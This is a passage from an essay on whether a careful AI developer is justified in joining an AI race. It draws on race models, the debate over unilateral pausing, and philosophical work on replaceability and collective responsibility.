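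Even for jobs, comparing a person with one replacement may be too simple. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that replacements form a chain. If George takes the post, the zealous chemist may go to another weapons factory and displace someone milder there, which would cancel some of the good George hoped to do. Similarly, if A closes, the researchers its rivals hire may make those rivals more careful as well as faster. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later played down such reasoning in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It advised people who expect to have little impact because they are replaceable to analyse their situation in much more detail before relying on that conclusion.

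MacAskill also considers the objection that an idealist in a lucrative job may adopt their colleagues' values. He suggests that idealists announce their intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing, or even sign a legally binding deed. Anthropic made such a public commitment when it originally promised to pause, but it withdrew the promise in 2026, partly because of competition. When A compares itself with its replacement, it should therefore use the risk it expects to take near the end of a race, which may be higher than the risk it would accept today.

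### Joining the race and hurrying it

A break-even calculation with illustrative numbers shows how an extra competitor can undo its own good effect. It assumes that a careful firm's system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's a 20% risk, that only the winner's system matters, and that the careful firm has an even chance of winning if it competes.

| What happens | Risk if the careful firm wins | Risk if the rival wins | Overall risk |
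|---|---|---|---|
| The careful firm stays out | Not applicable | 20% | 20% |
| It joins and nobody hurries | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| It joins and both hurry slightly | 12% | 22% | 17% |
| It joins and both hurry more | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| It joins and only the rival hurries | 10% | 30% | 20% |

If nobody hurries, the careful firm cuts the risk from 20% to 15% by joining. If the competition adds 5 percentage points to each firm's risk, that gain disappears, although the careful firm is still much safer than its rival. In the last row, the gain disappears even though the careful firm keeps all its precautions, because the rival cuts corners to beat it.

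When competition adds the same amount to both risks, joining makes the world safer only if:

Added risk < chance of winning × difference between the two firms' risks

If the careful firm has an even chance of winning and the difference is 10 points, joining can add at most 5 points without doing harm. If the firm had only a one-in-five chance, the limit would be 2 points.

The limit is also lower if another careful firm is already in the race. Suppose A's system would carry a 10% risk, B's 12% and C's 20%, and their chances of winning are 40%, 40% and 20%. The overall risk is 12.8%. If A withdraws and the others' chances rise in proportion, B's chance of winning becomes two in three and the overall risk rises to 14.7%. A's participation therefore lowers the risk by less than 2 percentage points, even though C's system is twice as risky as A's. A developer that compares itself with its most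 reckless rival exaggerates the good it does, unless that rival is most likely to replace it.

A country that starts a race can create the rival it fears. Mateusz, in work done at Convergence Analysis, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which led the Soviet Union to develop its own nuclear weapons. A US congressional commission on China has recommended a similar programme to build artificial general intelligence. Mateusz warns that this could set off the race the commission thought it was responding to, since as of early 2025 China's leaders seemed more interested in specific uses of AI than in general intelligence. He adds that the United States might finish a race better off than China but worse off than if it had never started one, and that advocates of racing often confuse these two comparisons. "Better us than them" compares only the possible winners, but a developer deciding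 whether to join a race needs to compare what happens if it joins with what happens if it stays out.

### A race model from 2013

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave an early mathematical account of why competitors might cut corners. In their model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

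A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is called enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so:

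s = μ/(en), or 1 if this is greater than 1

When another team joins, each team is less likely to win and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes a disaster. The benefit of cutting corners stays the same, so everyone cuts more. With μ = 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

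The teams would all prefer that everyone be more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model, and under its payoff formula, two teams with an enmity of 1 would each raise their expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5 if both took complete precautions.

Enmity corresponds to Amodei's worry about who would control a successful system. The more firmly each team believes that a rival's success would be terrible, the more risk it takes to prevent that success. With two teams, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 50%. The race can therefore become more dangerous if both teams believe that they had better be the ones to win.

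Adding teams usually increases the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can lower the risk when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

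The model's other assumptions limit what we can learn from it about a careful newcomer. Teams choose once, cannot negotiate and all have the same preferences, so none is more conscientious than the rest. But we can add by hand a third team that insists on complete precautions to the table's two teams with an enmity of 1, which each choose a safety level of 0.5. If the first two don't react, the third wins only about 4% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 48%. If the third team competes as the others do, the chance of disaster rises to 67%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that those willing to abandon safety may be the first to reach superintelligence.

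A careful team could avoid this dilemma if it were far enough ahead. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level in the model is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.8 gives 0.8. The model therefore gives a reason to want a careful leader to stay well ahead, as well as a reason not to add competitors.

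### The case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made that case in an October 2026 essay called *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that companies, employees and countries worried about AI should stop work on it even if their rivals will not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition and sets out his argument before replying to it.

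Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of a good outcome therefore depends on Plan C, his term for what to do without one. Under Plan C, the companies most concerned about safety stay as far ahead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superhuman, they pause together and work only on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies had already stopped on their own, they would have no lead to give them time for this work, and someone who cared less about safety would build the first superhuman system.

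Decker (2026) adds an economic reason in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize. Decker argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford closer monitoring and delays at risky moments, and that if the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up and take more risks.

The argument is strongest when a global pause is unlikely and stopping alone would do little to bring it about. In the break-even example, suppose the chance of a global pause is 20% if the careful firm keeps building, and a pause removes all the risk. Without a pause, the risk is 15% if the firm keeps building and 20% if it stops. If it builds, the overall risk is therefore 0.8 × 15%, or 12%. Stopping would have to raise the chance of a pause from 20% to 40% to match that. But if the firm's presence speeds up the race enough to make the risk without a pause 20% either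 way, any increase in the chance of a pause favours stopping.

According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks that calls for unilateral stopping make a global pause less likely. Mowshowitz disagrees, and thinks that people who leave the major laboratories and raise the alarm clearly help. He accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a pause may well fail and the world needs a fallback. But he doubts that one company or employee would ruin the fallback by stopping, and he expects reasonable versions of unilateral stopping to help even if no pause follows.

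### Time gained and time lost

Mowshowitz also objects that a careful company racing for years to build a lead brings dangerous AI closer for everyone. The company therefore has to subtract the time the world loses from the time it hopes to spend on safety at the end.

The two periods may not be equally useful. Safety researchers might learn more in a month with a nearly superhuman system than in a month with today's models, and Plan C would put a company's whole staff to work on the problem. If one month of this final effort is worth three months of ordinary safety research, a one-month lead makes up for bringing advanced AI forward by three months. But if the company's racing has brought it forward by four months, the world would have done more safety work if the company had not raced.

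CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead it can use of less than a month. The lead would be about three months if Anthropic had to stay ahead only of open-weight developers, but that would require the other leading American companies to join the final pause, or at least be as careful as Anthropic. Alexander's plan calls for safety-minded companies to pause together, so its success depends on which companies count as safety-minded and whether they trust one another.

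The length of the lead matters. Suppose the careful company's system would start with a 20% risk, the same as its rival's, and each month of final safety work would remove a tenth of the remaining risk. Six months of work would cut the risk to 10.6%, but one month would cut it only to 18%. With a one-month lead, even a company certain to win could justify adding no more than 2 points of risk by racing.

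### When every contender thinks it is the careful one

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects to the reasoning behind Plan C as well as its likely results. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it is functionally almost the same as a more openly nationalistic plan for American dominance in AI. Both plans hold that powerful AI is dangerous and that the good side should therefore build it first, but in most human conflicts both sides believe they are the good one. Alexander's earlier writing favoured methods that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin borrows this distinction and puts racing to get ahead in the second group.

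Suppose two firms each sincerely believe that their own system would carry a 10% risk and the other's 20%. Each joins the race expecting to cut the overall risk from 20% to 15%. If both systems would really carry a 20% risk, and the competition adds 5 points, the overall risk is 25%. If either firm had stayed out, the risk would have been 20%.

This objection makes a firm's confidence in its own carefulness poor evidence that its rivals would do worse, because a careless rival may be just as confident. When two firms each claim to be safer, one of them may still be right. But a firm that relies on this justification needs evidence that outsiders would accept, such as an independent comparison of the firms' safety practices.

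Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander says he too favours bargains that benefit everyone, so his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the most safety-conscious companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to pause, but he denies that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. For example, he thinks American party politics is vicious but still supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils. He would not ask Ukraine to surrender just because war is evil, or want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

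Pace answers with cases in which the lesser evil is also building the dangerous thing. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that worked on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

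The right analogy depends on how much danger the better side adds by taking part. A vote for the Democrats does not make the Republicans govern worse if they win, so supporting the lesser evil has little hidden downside. The second militia is a new threat to the government, and might lead the cartels to attack sooner. Alexander's comparison with an election is fair if an AI company's rivals would race just as hard and take just as many risks without it, but Pace's militia is a closer comparison if they are racing partly to beat it.

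Rivals might also become safer because a careful company is in the race. According to CA23, which is critical of Anthropic's strategy, the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That would count in favour of its decision to join, but it also narrows the gap in risk between the company and its rivals that would justify staying. If a rival's risk has fallen from 20% to 14% and the careful firm's is still 10%, an even chance of winning now lowers the overall risk by only 2 percentage points instead of 5. The firm would have to show that its rivals would return to their earlier practices if it left. A conditional pause like the one Irving proposes could show whether they would slow down, but a few weeks would probably be too short to show whether they would become more careless.

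## Responsibility when no single choice makes a difference

Suppose the rival and sameness premises are true. A, B and C will all build advanced AI, any one of them is enough to bring it about, and each system would be equally dangerous and arrive on the same day. According to the no-difference premise, A then has no reason to hold back and bears no blame for the result. The same is true of B and C. So if advanced AI causes a catastrophe, none of the three companies had a reason to stop and none is to blame, even though together they could have prevented it.

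Philosophers discuss this puzzle in relation to climate change, where one person's driving seems to make no difference to any flood or drought. The reasoning is that if an outcome will occur whatever you do, that outcome gives you no reason to act differently. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) follows Julia Nefsky in calling this the inefficacy argument.

Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while working to make such drives illegal. A company that keeps building while it calls for a global pause takes a similar position. Gunnemyr replies that one person's campaigning is also very unlikely to change the law, so the argument would excuse people from campaigning as well. This reply is weaker against a leading AI company, which has far more influence over governments than a motorist does.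 But then the company must use that influence, because it has conceded that the outcome gives it a reason to.

### Beans, switches and assassins

Jonathan Glover discussed the excuse "it makes no difference whether or not I do it" in a 1975 paper of that name. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The following week the bandits have doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Each bandit concludes that he has harmed no one, because nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

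Glover's solution was to divide the harm. If it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable loss, each act causes a hundredth of it. A bandit who does a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred people does as much harm as if he had taken one person's whole lunch. This works because the stolen beans add up to a lunch. In the example of the three developers, however, advanced AI either exists or does not, so A's withdrawal would not remove a third of it.

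Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes cases of both kinds. In one, a thousand torturers each flip a switch that increases the current through a victim by too little for him to feel. Together they cause him terrible pain. In another, two assassins shoot Parfit at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each assassin can truthfully say that Parfit would have died anyway, just as each of the three developers can say that advanced AI would have existed anyway.

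Parfit proposed that even an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The proposal needs a limit on which acts belong to the set. Suppose Fred Astaire is dancing in the distance when the assassins fire. If the assassins and Astaire had all acted differently, Parfit would have lived, but Astaire did nothing wrong. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That group is the two assassins, and in our example it is A, B and C, but not a fourth company that makes photo filters.

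This rule fails in other cases. Gunnemyr describes three neighbours who paint their boats with a cheap toxic paint, when any two painted boats are enough to destroy the life in a lake. Any two of the neighbours could have saved the lake by not using the paint, so there are three equally small groups and no way to choose between them. The same would be true of three AI developers if the work of any two were enough to produce a dangerous system, and each could say that the other two did the harm.

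The rule also gives an odd result when A builds and B only stands by as a backup. Advanced AI would have been avoided only if A had refrained and B had not been ready to step in, so the smallest group is A and B together, even though B built nothing.

Björn Petersson also questions what we should compare the group's acts with. The most similar alternative to all the torturers flipping their switches is one in which a single torturer refrains, and the victim would then have felt the same pain. To conclude that the group harmed him, we must instead imagine that nobody flipped a switch. Similarly, in the table of three developers, advanced AI is absent only in the row where all three refrain, and Parfit's principle needs a reason for comparing the actual outcome with that row.

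### Why belonging to a group should matter

Even if we can say which group did the harm, A can ask why belonging to that group should affect its decision. A does not control the group. If A leaves, two builders remain and the outcome is the same. A might accept that the three companies together acted terribly and still see nothing to gain by leaving.

Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are accountable for what the others do in it, whatever difference their own part makes. This fits a bank robbery better than an AI race, because AI competitors have no common plan and each would like the others to stop. For harms without a common plan, Kutz bases accountability on participation in a shared way of life that causes them, such as a culture of driving. Gunnemyr objects that this covers someone who lives in the culture but avoids the harmful products,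 and misses a hermit who burns coal in the forest for fun. By the same reasoning, a company that builds only harmless tools is not accountable for advanced AI just because it works in the AI industry.

Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren suggest that people belong to the group if they add to something that causes the harm once there is enough of it. Each torturer adds current, so each belongs. In Nefsky's counterexample, which concerns a good outcome, two starving hikers need granola bars from a vending machine that charges $4 for each and gives no change. One passer-by has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and a third has only a quarter. The quarter would add money to the machine, but it couldn't help feed anyone, so its owner has no reason to put it in. A small AI developer might likewise add to the world's total research without contributing anything to the system that does the harm.

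Gunnemyr's own answer, developed partly with Caroline Touborg, is that A has a reason not to build if its building makes the bad outcome more secure. Roughly, an outcome is more secure if more would have to change to prevent it. When all three developers build, all three would have to change course to prevent advanced AI. If A refrains, only the other two would. A's choice therefore affects how close the world is to avoiding the outcome, even though the outcome occurs either way.

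The account applies only if it is possible both for the outcome to occur and for it not to occur. The second possibility need not be likely, and Gunnemyr applies the account even to harm that will happen whatever the person does. But a sceptic could reply that making a catastrophe harder to prevent matters only if somebody might prevent it. If B and C might still change their minds, A's restraint has some chance of making a difference, and we again have to calculate when A's choice is pivotal. If they certainly will not, Gunnemyr must explain why it matters that the outcome was nearer to being avoided. He can say that A would be contributing to harm and that people have reason not to do so, but the sceptic denies this.

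### Adding to harm that will happen anyway

Barry and Øverland's *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions* examines that disagreement with a simpler case. Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and 50 other people shovel waste from their gardens into the water, the lake rises and Robinson drowns. In one version, all 51 loads are needed to drown him, so Tom clearly has a strong reason to stop. In another, Robinson has already drowned when Tom adds his waste, so Robinson's death gives Tom no reason to stop. The disagreement is about a third version, in which the other 50 loads are more than enough to drown Robinson and Tom knows it. A developer that knows others will build is in the same position.

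A sceptic thinks Tom has no more reason to stop in the disputed version than he has after Robinson's death, because he gets rid of his waste and nobody is worse off. Barry and Øverland take this view seriously and do not claim to refute it. The sceptic can explain why most people disagree. We associate dumping waste with flooding, and may still do so when the dumping makes no difference. In real life, we can also rarely be sure that dumping will make no difference.

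But the sceptic has trouble with a variation in which someone could still save Robinson by imposing a substantial burden on the people dumping waste. It seems fair to ask more of them than of a neighbour who dumped nothing. Yet if Tom has no reason to refrain from dumping, it is hard to see why he should bear more than the neighbour. The same question would arise if a government made AI developers bear most of the cost of averting a catastrophe. Few people would accept the developers' replaceability as a reason to charge an uninvolved business, such as a bakery, the same amount.

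Asking what would happen if everyone acted like Tom does not help much. As Parfit pointed out, Tom can happily accept a rule that lets everyone contribute when their contribution makes no difference. If we stop him from mentioning what others will do, the test becomes too strict. Glover gave an example in a later book: I might not want everyone to be heavily armed, but that does not mean I must stay unarmed when everyone around me has weapons. A developer could make the same argument about joining a race it did not start.

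Barry and Øverland propose instead that Tom's reason depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely he is to be among those who bring it about. Suppose it takes 40 loads to flood the island, and 51 people add one load each, one after another. Only the first 40 people drown Robinson. Before he acts, Tom has a 40 in 51 chance, or about 78%, of being among them. If 100 people were dumping waste, his chance would fall to 40%, and his reason to refrain would be weaker.

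On this view, if A, B and C are in an even race and only the first system causes harm, A has a one in three chance of being responsible for it. If A builds alone and B is a waiting backup, A is certain to be responsible. The reason against building is therefore three times as likely to apply to A in the second case, even though A is equally replaceable in both. A company that builds alone cannot weaken that reason by pointing to a rival that is waiting to build.

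Barry and Øverland still think the reason is weaker than an ordinary reason not to kill. Tom may add his waste if he must do so to save another person's life. That would not be permissible if Robinson could otherwise have survived. But Tom may not add it merely to help a friend tidy her garden. If he dumps the waste in order to dig up precious stones, he should share the proceeds with Robinson, or with Robinson's relatives if that is no longer possible. If his waste turns out to have been among the loads that drowned Robinson, he has no claim to the proceeds and also owes compensation.

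A developer that is certain others will replace it could thus defend building by pointing to lives it would save that its rivals would not. Ordinary profit would be a poor defence, particularly if the company kept it all. The requirement to share would also have to apply before any catastrophe, since one that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate.

These conclusions rest mainly on judgments about cases, and someone who thinks it is permissible for Tom to dump his waste for any reason at all will not accept them. But they show that there is a position between accepting the no-difference premise and treating replaceable and irreplaceable builders alike, which is that the certainty of replacement can weaken a reason without removing it.

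### Responsible only for what one could have avoided

The other half of the no-difference premise concerns blame after the fact. *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided* (Swenson 2019) defends the principle that a person is morally responsible for something only if they could have acted so that it would not, or at least might not, have happened. This principle appears to clear a replaceable developer of blame.

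In a case that supports the principle, John sees a child drowning and is too lazy to attempt a rescue. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have killed him before he reached the child. John seems responsible for not trying, but not for the child's death. If there had been no sharks, he would have been responsible for the death as well.

But people also hold Alissa responsible for a broken window when she and Emily each throw a rock through it, or when Emily would have broken it if Alissa had not, even though Alissa could not have saved the window in either case. Swenson argues that we confuse the degree of blame, or how much someone deserves, with its scope, or which events they are to blame for.

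In another pair of cases, George shoots and kills Henry. Georg shoots at Henrik in the same circumstances, but a large bird flies into the bullet's path. George is to blame for a death and Georg is not, so luck affects the scope of their blame. But they did the same thing for the same reasons, so on Swenson's view they deserve the same amount of blame. Similarly, Emily's presence reduces the number of things Alissa is responsible for, but it doesn't make Alissa any less blameworthy.

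Applied to A, with B as a waiting backup, this means A is not responsible for the existence of advanced AI, since it could not have avoided that. But A is responsible for *causing* advanced AI to exist, because it could have left that to B. Swenson thinks responsibility for causing the outcome is what matters in deciding who should pay for the damage, so Alissa owes the full price of the window. A's defence then reduces neither its blame nor the amount it owes.

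However, Swenson's cases show only that a backup does not reduce blame when the agent is unaware of it. Alissa did not know that Emily would throw a rock, and John did not know about the sharks. Both were willing to let something bad happen that they thought they could avoid, and it was a matter of luck that they could not. A developer that uses the replaceability argument claims to know that its choice makes no difference. That knowledge can matter, since a lifeguard who stays on the beach because he can see the sharks is less blameworthy than John.

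A developer that would have built the technology even if no one else would, and thought of its replaceability only when it needed an excuse, is much closer to Alissa. One test is whether the company would stop if it learned that its rivals had given up. Anthropic has at least answered this in advance, since it has said it will delay when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

### Two wrongs that do not cancel out

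*How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio 2004) argues that an agent can be responsible for an outcome without causing it, which is a less comfortable conclusion for the replaceable agent. In its example, a chemical leak will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, because the other didn't press the button.

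In a variant, a machine is set to press the second button, but the button jams. The first worker again reads his magazine. Sartorio thinks he is responsible for failing to try but, like the man who did not see the sharks, is lucky not to be responsible for the explosion. When there is a second worker, however, each is responsible for the explosion. Otherwise each would escape responsibility because of the other's wrongdoing, although the explosion happened only because both behaved badly.

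Sartorio also argues that neither worker's failure *caused* the explosion. In the case where the other button was jammed, the first worker's failure did not cause it, since pressing his own button would have achieved nothing. Whether a person or a machine controls the other button should not affect what his failure causes, so it did not cause the explosion in the original case either. The cause was that the two buttons did not go down together. Each worker shares responsibility for that joint failure, and therefore for the explosion. On this view, a person can be responsible for an outcome without causing it if they are responsible for something that did.

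The closest parallel is a joint pause that takes effect only if companies A and B both sign. Neither signs, and both go on to build advanced AI. Neither signature alone would have been enough, so each company can say that its own refusal changed nothing. By Sartorio's reasoning, both are responsible for the pause's failure. If B had wanted to sign but a technical fault had stopped its signature from arriving, A would be responsible only for its own refusal.

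Sartorio needs this indirect argument because the workers did nothing. Companies that build differ because the leading definitions of causation generally count a replaceable builder as a cause, or part of one. But the point about wrongs cancelling each other out applies to them too. If A and B each offer the excuse that the other would have acted just as badly, each is using the other's wrongdoing as an excuse.

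Sartorio holds that the first worker is still responsible even if the other was completely determined to do the wrong thing. This is the closest she comes to the case of a developer that is certain others will replace it, although she does not say that the first worker *knows* about the other's determination. If he did, he might reasonably use his last two seconds to try to escape.

Swenson and Sartorio agree about the sharks but disagree about redundant wrongdoers. For Swenson, it doesn't matter whether the obstacle is a shark or a person. Alissa could not have saved the window, so she is not responsible for its destruction. Sartorio would object that nobody is then responsible for it, even though two people deliberately broke it. Swenson can reply that both still deserve full blame for what they did. Sartorio reads Parfit as also doubting that it matters whether the obstacle is a natural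 mechanism or another moral agent. The dispute affects what we should blame A for, but neither side reduces one wrongdoer's blame because there is another.

### Dividing responsibility into shares

Another approach is to measure how responsible each agent is. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before the agent's own choice became decisive. An agent who is not a cause of the outcome gets 0. If A, B and C all build and one is enough to produce the outcome, B and C would both have to refrain before A's choice became decisive, so k is 2 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

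The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, is the average amount a member adds on joining a group, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. Three developers can join in six orders. In each order, the first to join changes the outcome from no advanced AI to advanced AI, and the other two add nothing. Developer A is first in two of the six orders, so its average contribution is 2/6, or 1/3.

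The two methods agree here but not in general. In the earlier example of an 11–0 vote, k is 5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. Each voter's Shapley value is 1/11, because the sixth voter to join creates the majority and each voter is sixth in 1/11 of the possible orders.

| What happened | Degree of responsibility for each | Shapley value for each |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers build, and one is enough | 1/3 | 1/3 |
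| Three developers build, and any two are enough | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Three developers build, and all three are needed | 1 | 1/3 |
| An 11–0 vote | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| A 6–5 vote, counting only the six winners | 1 | 1/6 |

Shapley values always add up to the whole, which is useful for dividing a bill. But they are the same whether each of three developers could have stopped the project alone or none of them could. The degree of responsibility distinguishes these cases because it measures how close each person's choice came to being decisive. These degrees need not add up to 1. In the 6–5 vote, the winners' degrees add up to 6.

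When A is the only builder and B is a waiting backup, A's degree of responsibility depends on whether we may imagine A refraining while B stays idle, as it actually was. The same question arose for the causal definitions. If we may imagine this, nothing else has to change and A's degree is 1. If that scenario is too strange to count, we must also suppose that B was not ready, which is one change, so A's degree is 1/2. Both are higher than the 1/3 that A gets when both its rivals are building.

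Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is roughly the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If A is certain that both its rivals will build, its degree of blame for building is 1/3. If A thinks it equally likely that both will build or that neither will, its degree of blame is 2/3, the average of 1/3 and 1. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness, A would have a score of 0 in the first case, no matter how much it would lose by refraining, because its building would not make the outcome any more likely.

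Neither measure can simply replace a moral judgment. If there were ten developers instead of three, each sufficient alone to produce the outcome, both measures would give A a share of 1/10. A could therefore reduce its share by helping seven more companies to build, but doing so hardly seems to make A less culpable. The law sometimes avoids this result by making each wrongdoer liable for the full damage and leaving them to settle the shares among themselves. The philosopher David Cooper doubted that group responsibility can always be divided among the members. As Friedenberg and Halpern recount, he compared it to the taste of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not from adding up a fixed amount from each.

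### Blaming the group

Friedenberg and Halpern start from the group instead. The 100 fishermen mentioned earlier will destroy the stocks in their lake if at least ten of them overfish. If they have no common language and no way to coordinate, the group has little blame. If they could easily have agreed on fines or installed sensors to monitor catches, it has a lot. The formula resembles the one for a single agent:

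Group blame = reduction in probability the group could have achieved × (N − extra cost of coordinating) / N

As before, N determines how much a given cost reduces blame. Suppose advanced AI is certain if A, B and C do nothing, but they could reduce its probability to 40% by setting up a verified pause at an extra cost of 3. If N is 10, the group's blame is the 0.6 drop in probability times (10 − 3)/10, or 0.42. If the pause needs all three, the Shapley value gives each of them 0.14. If A and B could set up the same pause at the same cost without C, they get 0.21 each and C gets nothing. If the extra cost were 9 instead of 3, the group's blame would fall to 0.06.

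This changes the question for a developer that is certain others will replace it. A has to say what would have happened if it had refrained while B and C carried on, and also what it could have done to get them to refrain too and what it would have had to give up to do so. AI companies know one another and signed a voluntary accord in September, so they cannot claim that they were unable to communicate, like fishermen without a common language. They could still argue that an enforceable agreement, especially one that included China, would have required extreme sacrifices or been impossible.

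Merely refraining does not always bring the blame score to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven in which five members vote against a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Members could have put pressure on one another, at some sacrifice. One of those who voted no has a blame score of 0.073. If changing her own vote had required less sacrifice, her score would have been 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who voted for the bill still scores 0.022, because she could have helped to persuade the rest. Similarly, a company that quietly left the AI race might bear a small share of the blame because it did not try to persuade the others to stop.

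In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) distinguish several kinds of responsibility for artificial agents that each choose a plan without knowing what the others will do. An agent is passively responsible if it allowed an outcome that it could have prevented, given what everyone else did. It has contributive responsibility if it belonged to a coalition that brought the outcome about. If three developers all build advanced AI, none is passively responsible for it, since none could have prevented it alone, but all three have contributive responsibility.

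Parker and colleagues show that when agents choose plans that minimise the responsibility they expect to bear for a bad outcome, they can often guarantee that it will not occur. This can work even when they cannot communicate and none of them could guarantee it alone. If A, B and C each refuse to join any group that builds advanced AI, nobody builds it.

This partly answers the question of why membership in a group should guide anyone. All three developers could follow a rule against taking part, and doing so would prevent the harm. If they all accept the no-difference premise instead, and each expects the others to build, all three will build. But the rule prevents the harm only if enough of them follow it. If A knows that B and C never will, the rule still requires A to abstain, even though abstaining no longer protects anybody. A's only remaining reason to follow the rule is that it does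 not want to be among those who did the harm. Many people would respect that reason, but the rule was attractive because following it could prevent the harm.

### Do people blame the replaceable less?

Wu and Gerstenberg's shipbuilder experiments provide some evidence about ordinary judgments of responsibility. In each of the three experiments, half of the 100 participants rated each craftsperson's responsibility for the finished ship from 0 to 100, while the other half judged gears in a working machine. The workers who built the ship always contributed equally.

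In the first experiment, each worker or gear had between zero and three possible replacements. The second allowed up to four and also varied how likely each was to be available, for instance by showing that some craftspeople were busy. The third also varied how available the original worker had been. The table gives the estimated drop in responsibility from having no possible replacement to having a certain one, with 95% intervals in brackets.

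| Experiment | Fall for workers, in points | Fall for gears, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Number of replacements | 28 (19 to 38) | 42 (20 to 64) |
| Number and availability of replacements | 13 (1 to 24) | 19 (8 to 31) |
| Availability of the original as well | 16 (9 to 22) | 24 (14 to 33) |

Workers kept most of their responsibility even where it fell the most. In the first experiment, estimated responsibility dropped from 88 for an irreplaceable worker to about 60 for one whose replacement was certain. The differences between actual cases were often smaller. In the second experiment, for example, a worker averaged 63.3 when four replacements were probably available and 69.5 when all four were probably busy.

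Participants also disagreed with one another, which the averages don't show. For between a fifth and just over a third of those who judged workers, the best-fitting model was one in which replacements did not matter at all. One wrote that the ship needed all three professions, so everyone had an equal share in its success regardless of how many others were available. That participant rejected something like the no-difference premise, while most of the others gave it some weight. Hardly anyone can have accepted it in full, since they would then have given a score near 0 to a worker for whom a replacement was certain to be available.

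There are good reasons not to read these scores as blame. The participants were giving credit for successes, and Wu and Gerstenberg were studying causal responsibility. The gears also lost more points than the people did, and people don't think gears deserve praise or blame.

Suppose a better experiment found that people blame a replaceable AI company half as much as an irreplaceable one. The company would know how much criticism to expect, but not whether the leniency was justified. People might be confusing the scope of blame with its degree, as Swenson believes they often do. They might have heard the excuse so often that it had begun to sound reasonable. Or they might have correctly noticed that a company which honestly and correctly believes it cannot prevent a harm is less callous than one which could prevent it and does not bother. Choosing between these explanations requires looking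 at what the company knew, why it built and what else it could have done. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their scores, and they recognised that moral questions seem to require both.
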